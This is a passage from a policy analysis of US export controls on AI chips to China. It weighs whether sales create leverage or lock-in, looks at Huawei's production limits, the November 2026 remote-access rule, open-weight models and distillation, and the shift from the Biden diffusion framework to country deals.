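The January rule sets conditions for the companies that buy and sell the chips, such as screening customers and passing tests. It doesn't require the Chinese government to change any policy. The U.S. government demands the 15 and 25 percent payments from American companies, although Chinese customers may bear some of the cost. Trump and Kessler defended the sales mostly with arguments about market share and money. Trump said the H200 decision would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology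 ecosystem" in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The closest thing to an exception came in July 2025, when Lutnick said the return of the H20 was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. But Washington was offering to lift a ban in exchange for materials that China had restricted, not threatening a customer that had come to depend on the H20. China's control of rare earths may have done as much to restore the sales as any American plan to create dependence. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider negotiations.

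The H200 decision also came after a summit, and Beijing may have offered something privately. Neither government has published a commitment that China must keep to continue receiving H200s.

Without such a commitment, the threat of a cutoff is much weaker, because a buyer will make concessions only if they make its supply safer. Suppose a Chinese buyer would lose 31 from a cutoff, as in the earlier example of chips that last five years. The buyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance of losing its supply if it refuses an American demand, and a 40 percent chance even if it agrees, because Congress or the next president might stop the sales anyway. Agreeing lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, so the buyer will give up at most a fifth of 31, or about 6. If agreeing made the supply completely safe, the buyer would give up as much as 60 percent of 31, or about 19.

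A Chinese company had good reason to expect supply interruptions however it behaved. Within nine months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again for a fee and then approved a far stronger chip, and by late 2026 senators of both parties wanted tighter controls. Buyers facing that uncertainty have a reason to prepare for a cutoff, but they don't know what they could do to avoid one.

Washington may have good reason not to make demands. Drezner's work suggests that an adversary will accept large losses to avoid looking weak, so an open ultimatum over chips might well fail. But if Washington never intends to make a demand, gaining leverage is not a reason to sell, and the remaining arguments for selling are market share and holding back Huawei.

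## Whether chip sales keep China on American technology

The arguments about market share and Huawei both depend on lock-in, which means that customers stay with a supplier because switching would take time, cost money or reduce performance. If Chinese developers find it hard to switch from Nvidia chips, each sale makes the next one more likely and keeps work away from Huawei. If they can switch fairly easily, a sale gives China computing power and the United States little beyond the payment.

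### What it takes to leave CUDA

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework that runs on many makers' chips. PyTorch passes each step of the calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a kernel, a small program for one kind of chip. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning kernels for CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about 12 years younger. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often call CANN buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

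A team that wants to move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips first checks whether the CANN software has a kernel for every operation the model uses, and writes any that are missing. It then converts the parameters to a number format the chip supports and compares the results with the original model's, because small rounding differences can change the answers. Finally, it tunes the program for speed, because poor software can waste most of a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one piece of software and 9,228 with another.

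Differences in networking add to the work of switching. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others but only about 100 to chips outside the rack. Programmers therefore keep the parts of a program that exchange the most data within one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 weaker chips at about 400 gigabytes a second each, so a program written for Nvidia's racks has to divide its work differently to run well there.

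Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, said in September 2025 that many engineers already knew Nvidia's tools and were reluctant to switch, according to TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair*. Xu called this "an engineer's habit issue", but Huawei has an interest in blaming habit because its own software crashes. Huawei has refused to make its chips run CUDA programs, partly because it fears that CUDA could one day become unavailable. It has made switching easier in other ways. The Ascend 950, its newest AI chip, organises calculations more like an Nvidia chip does, and Huawei has released much of CANN for anyone to modify. It also sends engineers to big customers, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, to help them convert their training code.

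### Running a model is easier to move than training one

A developer can copy a finished model to any machine and needs only the inference kernels to run it there. The developer can test these kernels on one server, move some customers across, and keep the Nvidia chips as a backup.

Training also needs kernels that calculate how to change each parameter, and researchers keep needing new ones as they alter the model's design. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a small numerical error can spoil a run long after it starts.

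Reliability also matters much more for training than for answering customers' questions. Suppose each chip in a training cluster of 10,000 has a fault that stops the run once every five years on average. The cluster will stop about every 4.4 hours, and if each restart takes 20 minutes, the run will lose about 7 percent of its time. If each chip fails once a year instead, the cluster will stop about every 53 minutes and lose about 28 percent. When a chip answering customers' questions fails, the company loses only the server containing that chip.

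Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei focused on winning the market for chips that run models.

But the two jobs overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer could have Ascend chips generate the model's attempts at each task while Nvidia chips update the parameters. Huawei could gain a share of training this way before developers trust its chips with a whole training run.

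### What Chinese developers have moved so far

By Blablová and Rahman's count, more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. iFlytek followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1.

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to use Huawei chips to train R2, the planned successor to the model that had made it famous. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is the best evidence that lock-in was still strong for training, because DeepSeek was one of China's most capable developers and had help from Huawei's own engineers.

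DeepSeek kept working with Huawei. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for running models, supports a compact number format that DeepSeek's V4 model uses, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. DeepSeek had bought 160,000 Huawei chips, according to a September 2026 headline in HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). If that is right, its purchases were equal to about a tenth of Huawei's expected output for the year.

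Huawei's training systems were still at an early stage that month. Xu told reporters that systems built on the 950DT, the version meant for training, were in testing, and that supply of the 950PR was not very large (凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026)). Huawei was also setting up and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expected six or seven Chinese developers to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, which would need clusters of about that size.

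Huawei's CANN software is improving as more people use it. Developers from outside Huawei now make up 61 percent of those working on it, according to Huawei's September keynote, as reported in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). But only about 5,200 developers were active each month.

### The CNAS argument and the reply

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2025 that chip sales would not make China dependent for long. Its paper *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator. The maker doesn't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later replace it or combine it with other power sources. An electricity company, by contrast, can change the price or cut off the supply.

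CNAS also points to American companies that have reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Google DeepMind moved its training to Google's own chips, and Anthropic moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. If these companies could switch without political pressure, Chinese developers with strong encouragement from their government probably can too.

These examples show that good engineers can move off CUDA, but the American companies had an easier task. They moved to powerful Taiwanese-made chips with plentiful memory, and Google had spent years writing software for its own chips. A Chinese developer has to move to a weaker chip that is in short supply. The DeepSeek failure came within months of the CNAS essay and suggests that "not for long" could still mean several years.

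CNAS expects Washington to gain little from those years. China's government would keep paying for domestic chips whatever Nvidia sold, so the sales would speed up Chinese AI without slowing Chinese chipmaking. The full version in Just Security adds that export controls had already led Chinese companies to see American firms as unreliable suppliers.

People who favour selling reply that Huawei gains most if Nvidia is absent from the Chinese market. Epoch AI, which is not arguing for sales, describes how this could happen. Nvidia's software became so good partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and found the faults. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they do their hardest work on Huawei's instead, and Huawei fixes the problems they find and learns what its next chip should do. Each Nvidia chip they buy for training deprives Huawei of some of that experience.

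One of the main reasons people give for allowing Nvidia's sales is that they would deprive Huawei of revenue. This argument is weaker, at least for now, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, as *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and Huawei can make 25. If Nvidia sells them 50, Huawei still sells all 25. Nvidia's sales reduce Huawei's only when they exceed 75. Nvidia's absence may let Huawei charge more, but Huawei still can't sell more chips than it can make. Modest Nvidia sales would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's revenue.

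### How Beijing treated the chips on offer

China's government resisted American chips even when Washington allowed their sale, which suggests that lock-in does not work as its supporters hope. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all ordered large numbers of H20s, but the government did not want them to become so dependent on American chips. In 2025 it used energy-efficiency rules to discourage the use of certain American chips and warned publicly that they were a security risk.

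Beijing was stricter with the H200. After Washington approved sales in early 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, required its approval for each purchase and for months granted almost none. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, the government told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that it would allow limited purchases, but each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not suffice. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

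By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of these kept outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, but it does not have enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Those chips would draw about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

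A chip's location matters less for training a model than for running it. A company can train a model in Hong Kong, copy the finished parameters to the mainland and run them there on Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing's rule therefore lets Chinese developers use Nvidia chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves much of the mainland market for Huawei.

Beijing was prepared to turn down more computing power than Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, would produce in all of 2026, even though Chinese developers were short of it. If the roughly ten approved companies had each bought 100,000 H200s, they would have gained as much raw computing power as a million of Nvidia's earlier H100s provide. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s.

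Beijing may also have been bargaining. A government that appears not to need the H200 is more likely to be offered a stronger chip, and China and the United States were negotiating over trade throughout this period. But Beijing's approvals in July and August followed the pattern of a buyer preparing for a cutoff. It allowed imports for the work that was hardest to move, kept the quantities small and made companies justify each order.

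The addiction argument seems to be right that Chinese companies want American chips, but wrong to assume that the decision is theirs. A company that buys Nvidia chips gets a better product and bears only a small part of the risk that Washington will later use China's dependence against it. The Chinese government has to consider the whole risk, so it has a reason to allow fewer imports than companies would like.

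### What China can make

Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*; Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*).

| Supplier | AI chips sold in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
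| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Other Chinese makers | 573,000 | 14% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |

Nvidia says it had 95 percent of the market before the export controls. Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei had overtaken it in China. Huawei's reported lead is a poor measure of what customers prefer, because the American and Chinese governments had blocked nearly all of Nvidia's sales there that year.

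Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, estimated that Chinese makers together would ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025.

Huawei produces far less computing power than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, but that their total computing power will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's because each chip is much weaker. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also gave a figure of 4 percent for 2026, assuming that Huawei would make two million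 chips, and projected a fall to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

One reason is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. In 2025 fewer than half of its most advanced chips worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to produce a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar work.

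Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than processors do. SMIC could probably make enough processors for millions of AI chips a year, but each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Huawei's older Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of those chips, before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and breaks down Huawei's output for that year by the source of its memory.

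| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and half use no HBM. The 950PR's slower memory can deliver 1,600 gigabytes a second. With the 70-billion-parameter model used to compare the H20 and the 910C, the chip could produce at most 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 for the H20. Huawei recommends the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, when the processor can work on many tokens at once without fetching the parameters again for each one.

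Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping HBM, but named no source.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, led by the memory maker CXMT, but if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would still produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, still well below what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. China could run a great many AI services on that much computing power, but its developers would struggle to keep up with American ones in training.

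China therefore still depends heavily on foreign technology, but mostly on the memory and manufacturing equipment that the United States and its allies refuse to sell it. Huawei's weakness comes from those refusals, not from Nvidia's chip sales.

### Whether the controls caused China's drive for its own chips

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about $20 billion. In its 2017 AI plan, it listed hardware as one of the country's weak points. Huawei released its first Ascend chip in 2018 and a much more powerful one, the Ascend 910, in 2019. China's leaders wanted their own supply before anyone cut them off, like the European governments that founded Urenco while American fuel was still cheap and plentiful.

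Some of this effort did follow earlier American pressure. Washington cut off ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei's suppliers in 2019. Those measures made Huawei more determined but also held it back at first. Xu recalled that Huawei had so few Ascend 910 chips that it did not dare sell them to internet companies, and kept them for important national industries and public services. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Xu said the controls forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. The controls may explain the supply chain, but the first Ascend chip came out before the 2019 restrictions.

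The 2022 controls changed what Chinese companies did more than what their government wanted. Before the controls, the state funded domestic chips while the companies bought Nvidia's. Afterwards the companies could no longer count on getting the best American chips, so using Huawei's for some of their work became worth the extra effort. The government also spent more, raising about $47 billion in 2024 for a third round of the national chip fund. It would probably have increased spending somewhat anyway, because ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made AI chips far more valuable to every country.

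The American measures also worked against each other. Restrictions on finished chips sent customers to Huawei, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory limited how many chips it could make for them. Many people who favour selling chips to China would keep the restrictions on equipment, which would leave Huawei with the same production problems and more competition. Washington came close to that policy when it approved sales of the H200 to China, but Beijing blocked most of them.

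Nobody has tried large, unrestricted chip sales to China since 2022. Nvidia delivered about a million chips there in 2024, mostly models it had weakened to meet American rules, and customers knew that Washington might ban those too. Beijing's refusals in 2025 and 2026 came after Washington had changed the rules several times, so they can't show how Beijing would have responded to a steady supply of good chips.

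The closest thing to a test is the period before 2022, when Nvidia could sell China its best chips and had at least 90 percent of the market. The Chinese government kept funding alternatives anyway, which suggests that open sales can keep Chinese companies on American chips for years without persuading the state to stop building its own. But AI was much less important then, and Huawei's chips were much worse. Once Huawei had a chip as good as the Ascend 950, Beijing might have limited imports to protect it even if Washington had never restricted sales.

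## What the buyer keeps: chips, rented computing and models

If the United States cut off a Chinese AI company, the company would keep its chips, but it could lose access the same day to rented computing power and to any model it used on an American company's machines. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would keep running because its developer cannot recall the copies.

| Form of sale | What the seller can stop | What the buyer keeps |
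|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips, repairs, software updates | The chips, and any model trained on them |
| Rented computing | All further use | Models and data it has copied out |
| Hosted model | All further use | The answers it has received |
| Open-weight model | Later versions | The model itself |

A customer who rents chips can still keep a lot, although renting seems much safer for the seller than selling them. A developer that rents chips for three months to train a model can download the finished parameters and run the model elsewhere. It also saves copies during training so that it can recover from faults. After a sudden cutoff, it could resume training from the latest copy if it found other chips.

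### What 100,000 H200s could train

Washington cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 percent of that. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, 100,000 of them would perform

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

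That much computing could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The model could be larger if it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to outside estimates. In 90 days the chips could train about 15 models like GPT-4 or complete about three fifths of Grok 4's training. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more operations, but their developers don't publish the figures. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take these chips almost ten months. Developers also need computing power for experiments and failed runs, so a company with only these chips would struggle to match the leaders.

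How much the sale adds depends on what the buyer would have used otherwise. If the H200s are added to the Chinese chips it would have bought anyway, the gain is the full 3 × 10²⁶. If they replace 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, which have about half the processing performance, the gain is about 1.5 × 10²⁶, or more if Huawei's software leaves more of the chips' speed unused.

Even then, China as a whole may gain the full amount. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so a company that buys H200s leaves the Ascends it would have bought for another Chinese company. H200s replace Chinese chips in the country as a whole only if the sale leads Huawei to make fewer. The 100,000 H200s would add the equivalent of about 11 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

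If the buyer uses the chips only to run finished models, they can serve many people. Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters for 40 users at once. The chip reads all the parameters from memory once to produce one token for each of the 40 users, which limits each user to at most 69 tokens a second. Together the chips could serve four million users at a time and produce about 24 trillion tokens a day.

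That might be harmless if the users want help with homework, but much less so if they are software agents looking for weaknesses in computer networks. The seller can also do little to hold the buyer to this use. Hiscott (2025), in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, points out that American companies have no control over what customers do with chips they have bought.

### The H20, the H200 and the Ascend 950

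Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can serve one user, but as more users share each reading of the parameters, the arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. With one-byte parameters and two operations per parameter, this happens at about

users = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second).

That is about 19 users for the H20, compared with about 103 for the H200. The table shows the same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model and includes both versions of the Ascend 950 (the 950PR for running models and the 950DT for training them).

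| Chip | 16-bit operations a second, trillions | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Most tokens a second, one user | Most tokens a second, many users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 57 | 1,060 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 69 | 7,060 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1.6 | 23 | 3,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 4.0 | 57 | 3,600 |

These are upper limits that ignore the memory each conversation needs. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the last column for all four chips.

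The H20 is two and a half times as fast as the 950PR for one user, but a 950PR serving many users at once can produce more than three times as many tokens as an H20. The H20's good memory helps most when a customer wants fast answers and has few users per chip. For training, where arithmetic matters more, an H200 does the work of nearly seven H20s or about two Ascend 950s. Hiscott writes that, under Huawei's plans, the company will not have a chip that competes with the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

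### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese developers can also use American chips without owning them. According to Hiscott, ByteDance and Alibaba were renting large numbers of them in Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia by late 2025. Since 2023 a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips without one. This was because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

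Hiscott argues that the United States should rent out chips instead of selling them. The provider could check who its customers are, watch for very large training runs and refuse to serve a country such as China. It would also earn money every year instead of once.

But Hiscott has in mind data centres in the United States or closely allied countries. When a local company in Malaysia owns the chips, Washington can't switch them off itself and has to threaten to cut off the company's future supplies. It also has to know who the company's customers are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

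### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access in mid-November 2026. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.

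A "large amount" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H200's TPP is about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At 40 percent use, 760 H200s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than 1 percent of what the 100,000 chips could do. Training GPT-4 on them would take about two years.

The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but that would suit running models better than training one, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

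Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk restrictions on their future supplies. When Congress imposed new conditions on existing nuclear customers in 1978, it gave them about two years.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. The US government may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

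John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, and asks whether better enforcement of the existing rules would have done more than new licences.

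Another complaint is that BIS did not write the rule itself. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

Morrison Foerster raises a legal problem that could matter more to customers. It says the rule takes a "contestable" position on the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Earlier BIS opinions had given operators reason to think this access was allowed. If Washington can reinterpret past deals, customers have less reason to believe that keeping to today's terms will protect their supply.

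The rule also restricts rentals, which the provider can switch off, while Washington's published policy still allows licences for selling H200s to China outright. Washington treats the two differently partly because data centres abroad can hold Nvidia's newest chips, which China may not buy. A Chinese company that can't rent has more reason to buy American chips, which it would keep after a cutoff, or to invest in Huawei's. Washington could use the new licences to allow some supervised rentals, but so far it has presented the rule mainly as a way to close a loophole.

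### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards and share copies. The developer also can't change or discontinue the copies they hold, which makes open weights attractive to anyone who fears being cut off.

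The American government briefly planned to control exports of parameters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule from January 2025, required a licence to export the parameters of certain advanced models that their developers had kept private. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which the 100,000 H200s would reach in about a month. The Trump administration never enforced the requirement, and the November rule removed it. The leading American developers still keep the parameters of their best models private for commercial and safety reasons.

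Hosted access therefore looks like the best export for a seller that wants to be able to cut off supply, but American developers mostly refuse to sell it to China. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. Some Chinese users get around these limits through foreign accounts or resellers. The developers can close those accounts when they find them, but because they don't officially offer the service in China, they can't threaten to withdraw it.

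One reason for refusing is that customers can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. In this process, called distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, and the copy is usually worse, but distillation can save much of the cost of developing the same abilities itself. In this respect a hosted model is a little like a reactor that leaves plutonium in its used fuel, since ordinary use of both produces something a determined customer can put to another purpose.

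People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against distillation in the autumn of 2026. Chinese companies released no major flagship model for about two months, which some people took as proof that they had depended on copying. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. 佘 argues that the release of a better model after the defences had tightened disproves the idea that Chinese progress is all copying. Moonshot attributes the success of its previous model, Kimi K3, to original design changes.

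The release is good evidence against the strongest version of the accusation but provides little evidence about milder ones. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in the later stages of training. A stronger model's answers can be especially useful in those stages. Moonshot could also have collected such answers before the defences tightened, though no public evidence shows that it did.

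### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. He looked back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

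This kind of gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. The true gap between developers may be larger, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October and about seven months for a test of furniture assembly from photographs. AISI found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Part of the cybersecurity gap may be deliberate, since Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its parameters.

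Open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 20 of them. Most customers will pay someone else to run it. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

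Some open-weight models are much cheaper. AISI found that Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved.

### What a trailing model is worth as leverage

The formula for the cost of a cutoff, C = T·b + K + (H − T)(b − s), gives a rough idea of how little influence a hosted model might bring. Suppose a company gets a benefit of 10 a year (b) from the best American model and would get 9 (s) from an open-weight one. Changing models is much easier than changing chips, so say it takes a tenth of a year (T) and costs 1 (K). Over ten years the company would lose

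0.1 × 10 + 1 + 9.9 × 1 = 11.9.

If the seller offered only a trailing model, no better than the free one, s would also be 10 and the loss would fall from 49 in the original example to 2. The company would then give up almost nothing to keep its access, even though the seller could end that access in seconds.

A few customers would lose much more. Three months can matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest models, or to a laboratory racing to a discovery. Three months also means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed models because each new one can do valuable work that open-weight models can't yet do. Routine work is easier to move to open-weight models, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will take a growing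 share of repetitive automation.

To gain influence from a hosted model, an American company would have to offer one of its best models and improve it fast enough to stay ahead of free ones. Offering such a model to China would also give Chinese developers better answers to copy.

Open-weight models give Chinese developers little power to threaten their users either. If Moonshot stopped publishing new versions, users would keep the ones they had. They would still need chips to run the models, and users outside China would mostly buy or rent American chips.

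## Exporting complete American AI systems to partner countries

American developers won't sell hosted models to China, but they sell them in most other countries, where customers can often also buy Nvidia's newest chips. Washington wants these countries to build on American technology without letting the chips or their computing power reach China. To do this, the Biden administration planned to ration chips by country. The Trump administration replaced that plan with individual deals and a government-supported sales programme.

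### From rationing to promotion

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025, would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could have bought chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none. About 120 countries in between, among them India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have been limited to 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 H200s, through 2027.

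A country in the middle group could have got more chips by accepting conditions. Its limit would have doubled if its government had signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A local company that met strict security requirements could have applied for its own allowance of about 320,000 such chips over two years. American cloud companies could also have built data centres there, with at most 7 percent of their computing power in any one country.

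Rationing gave Washington bargaining leverage with every country in the group, but it also ranked Israel and Poland below Spain. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it burdened American companies and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS formally repealed the rule 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

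In the meantime, the regulations still required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose parent company was in China or another embargoed country, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An Indonesian company could therefore import Nvidia's best chips without a licence until November 2026, when BIS began requiring one for Indonesia and four other countries.

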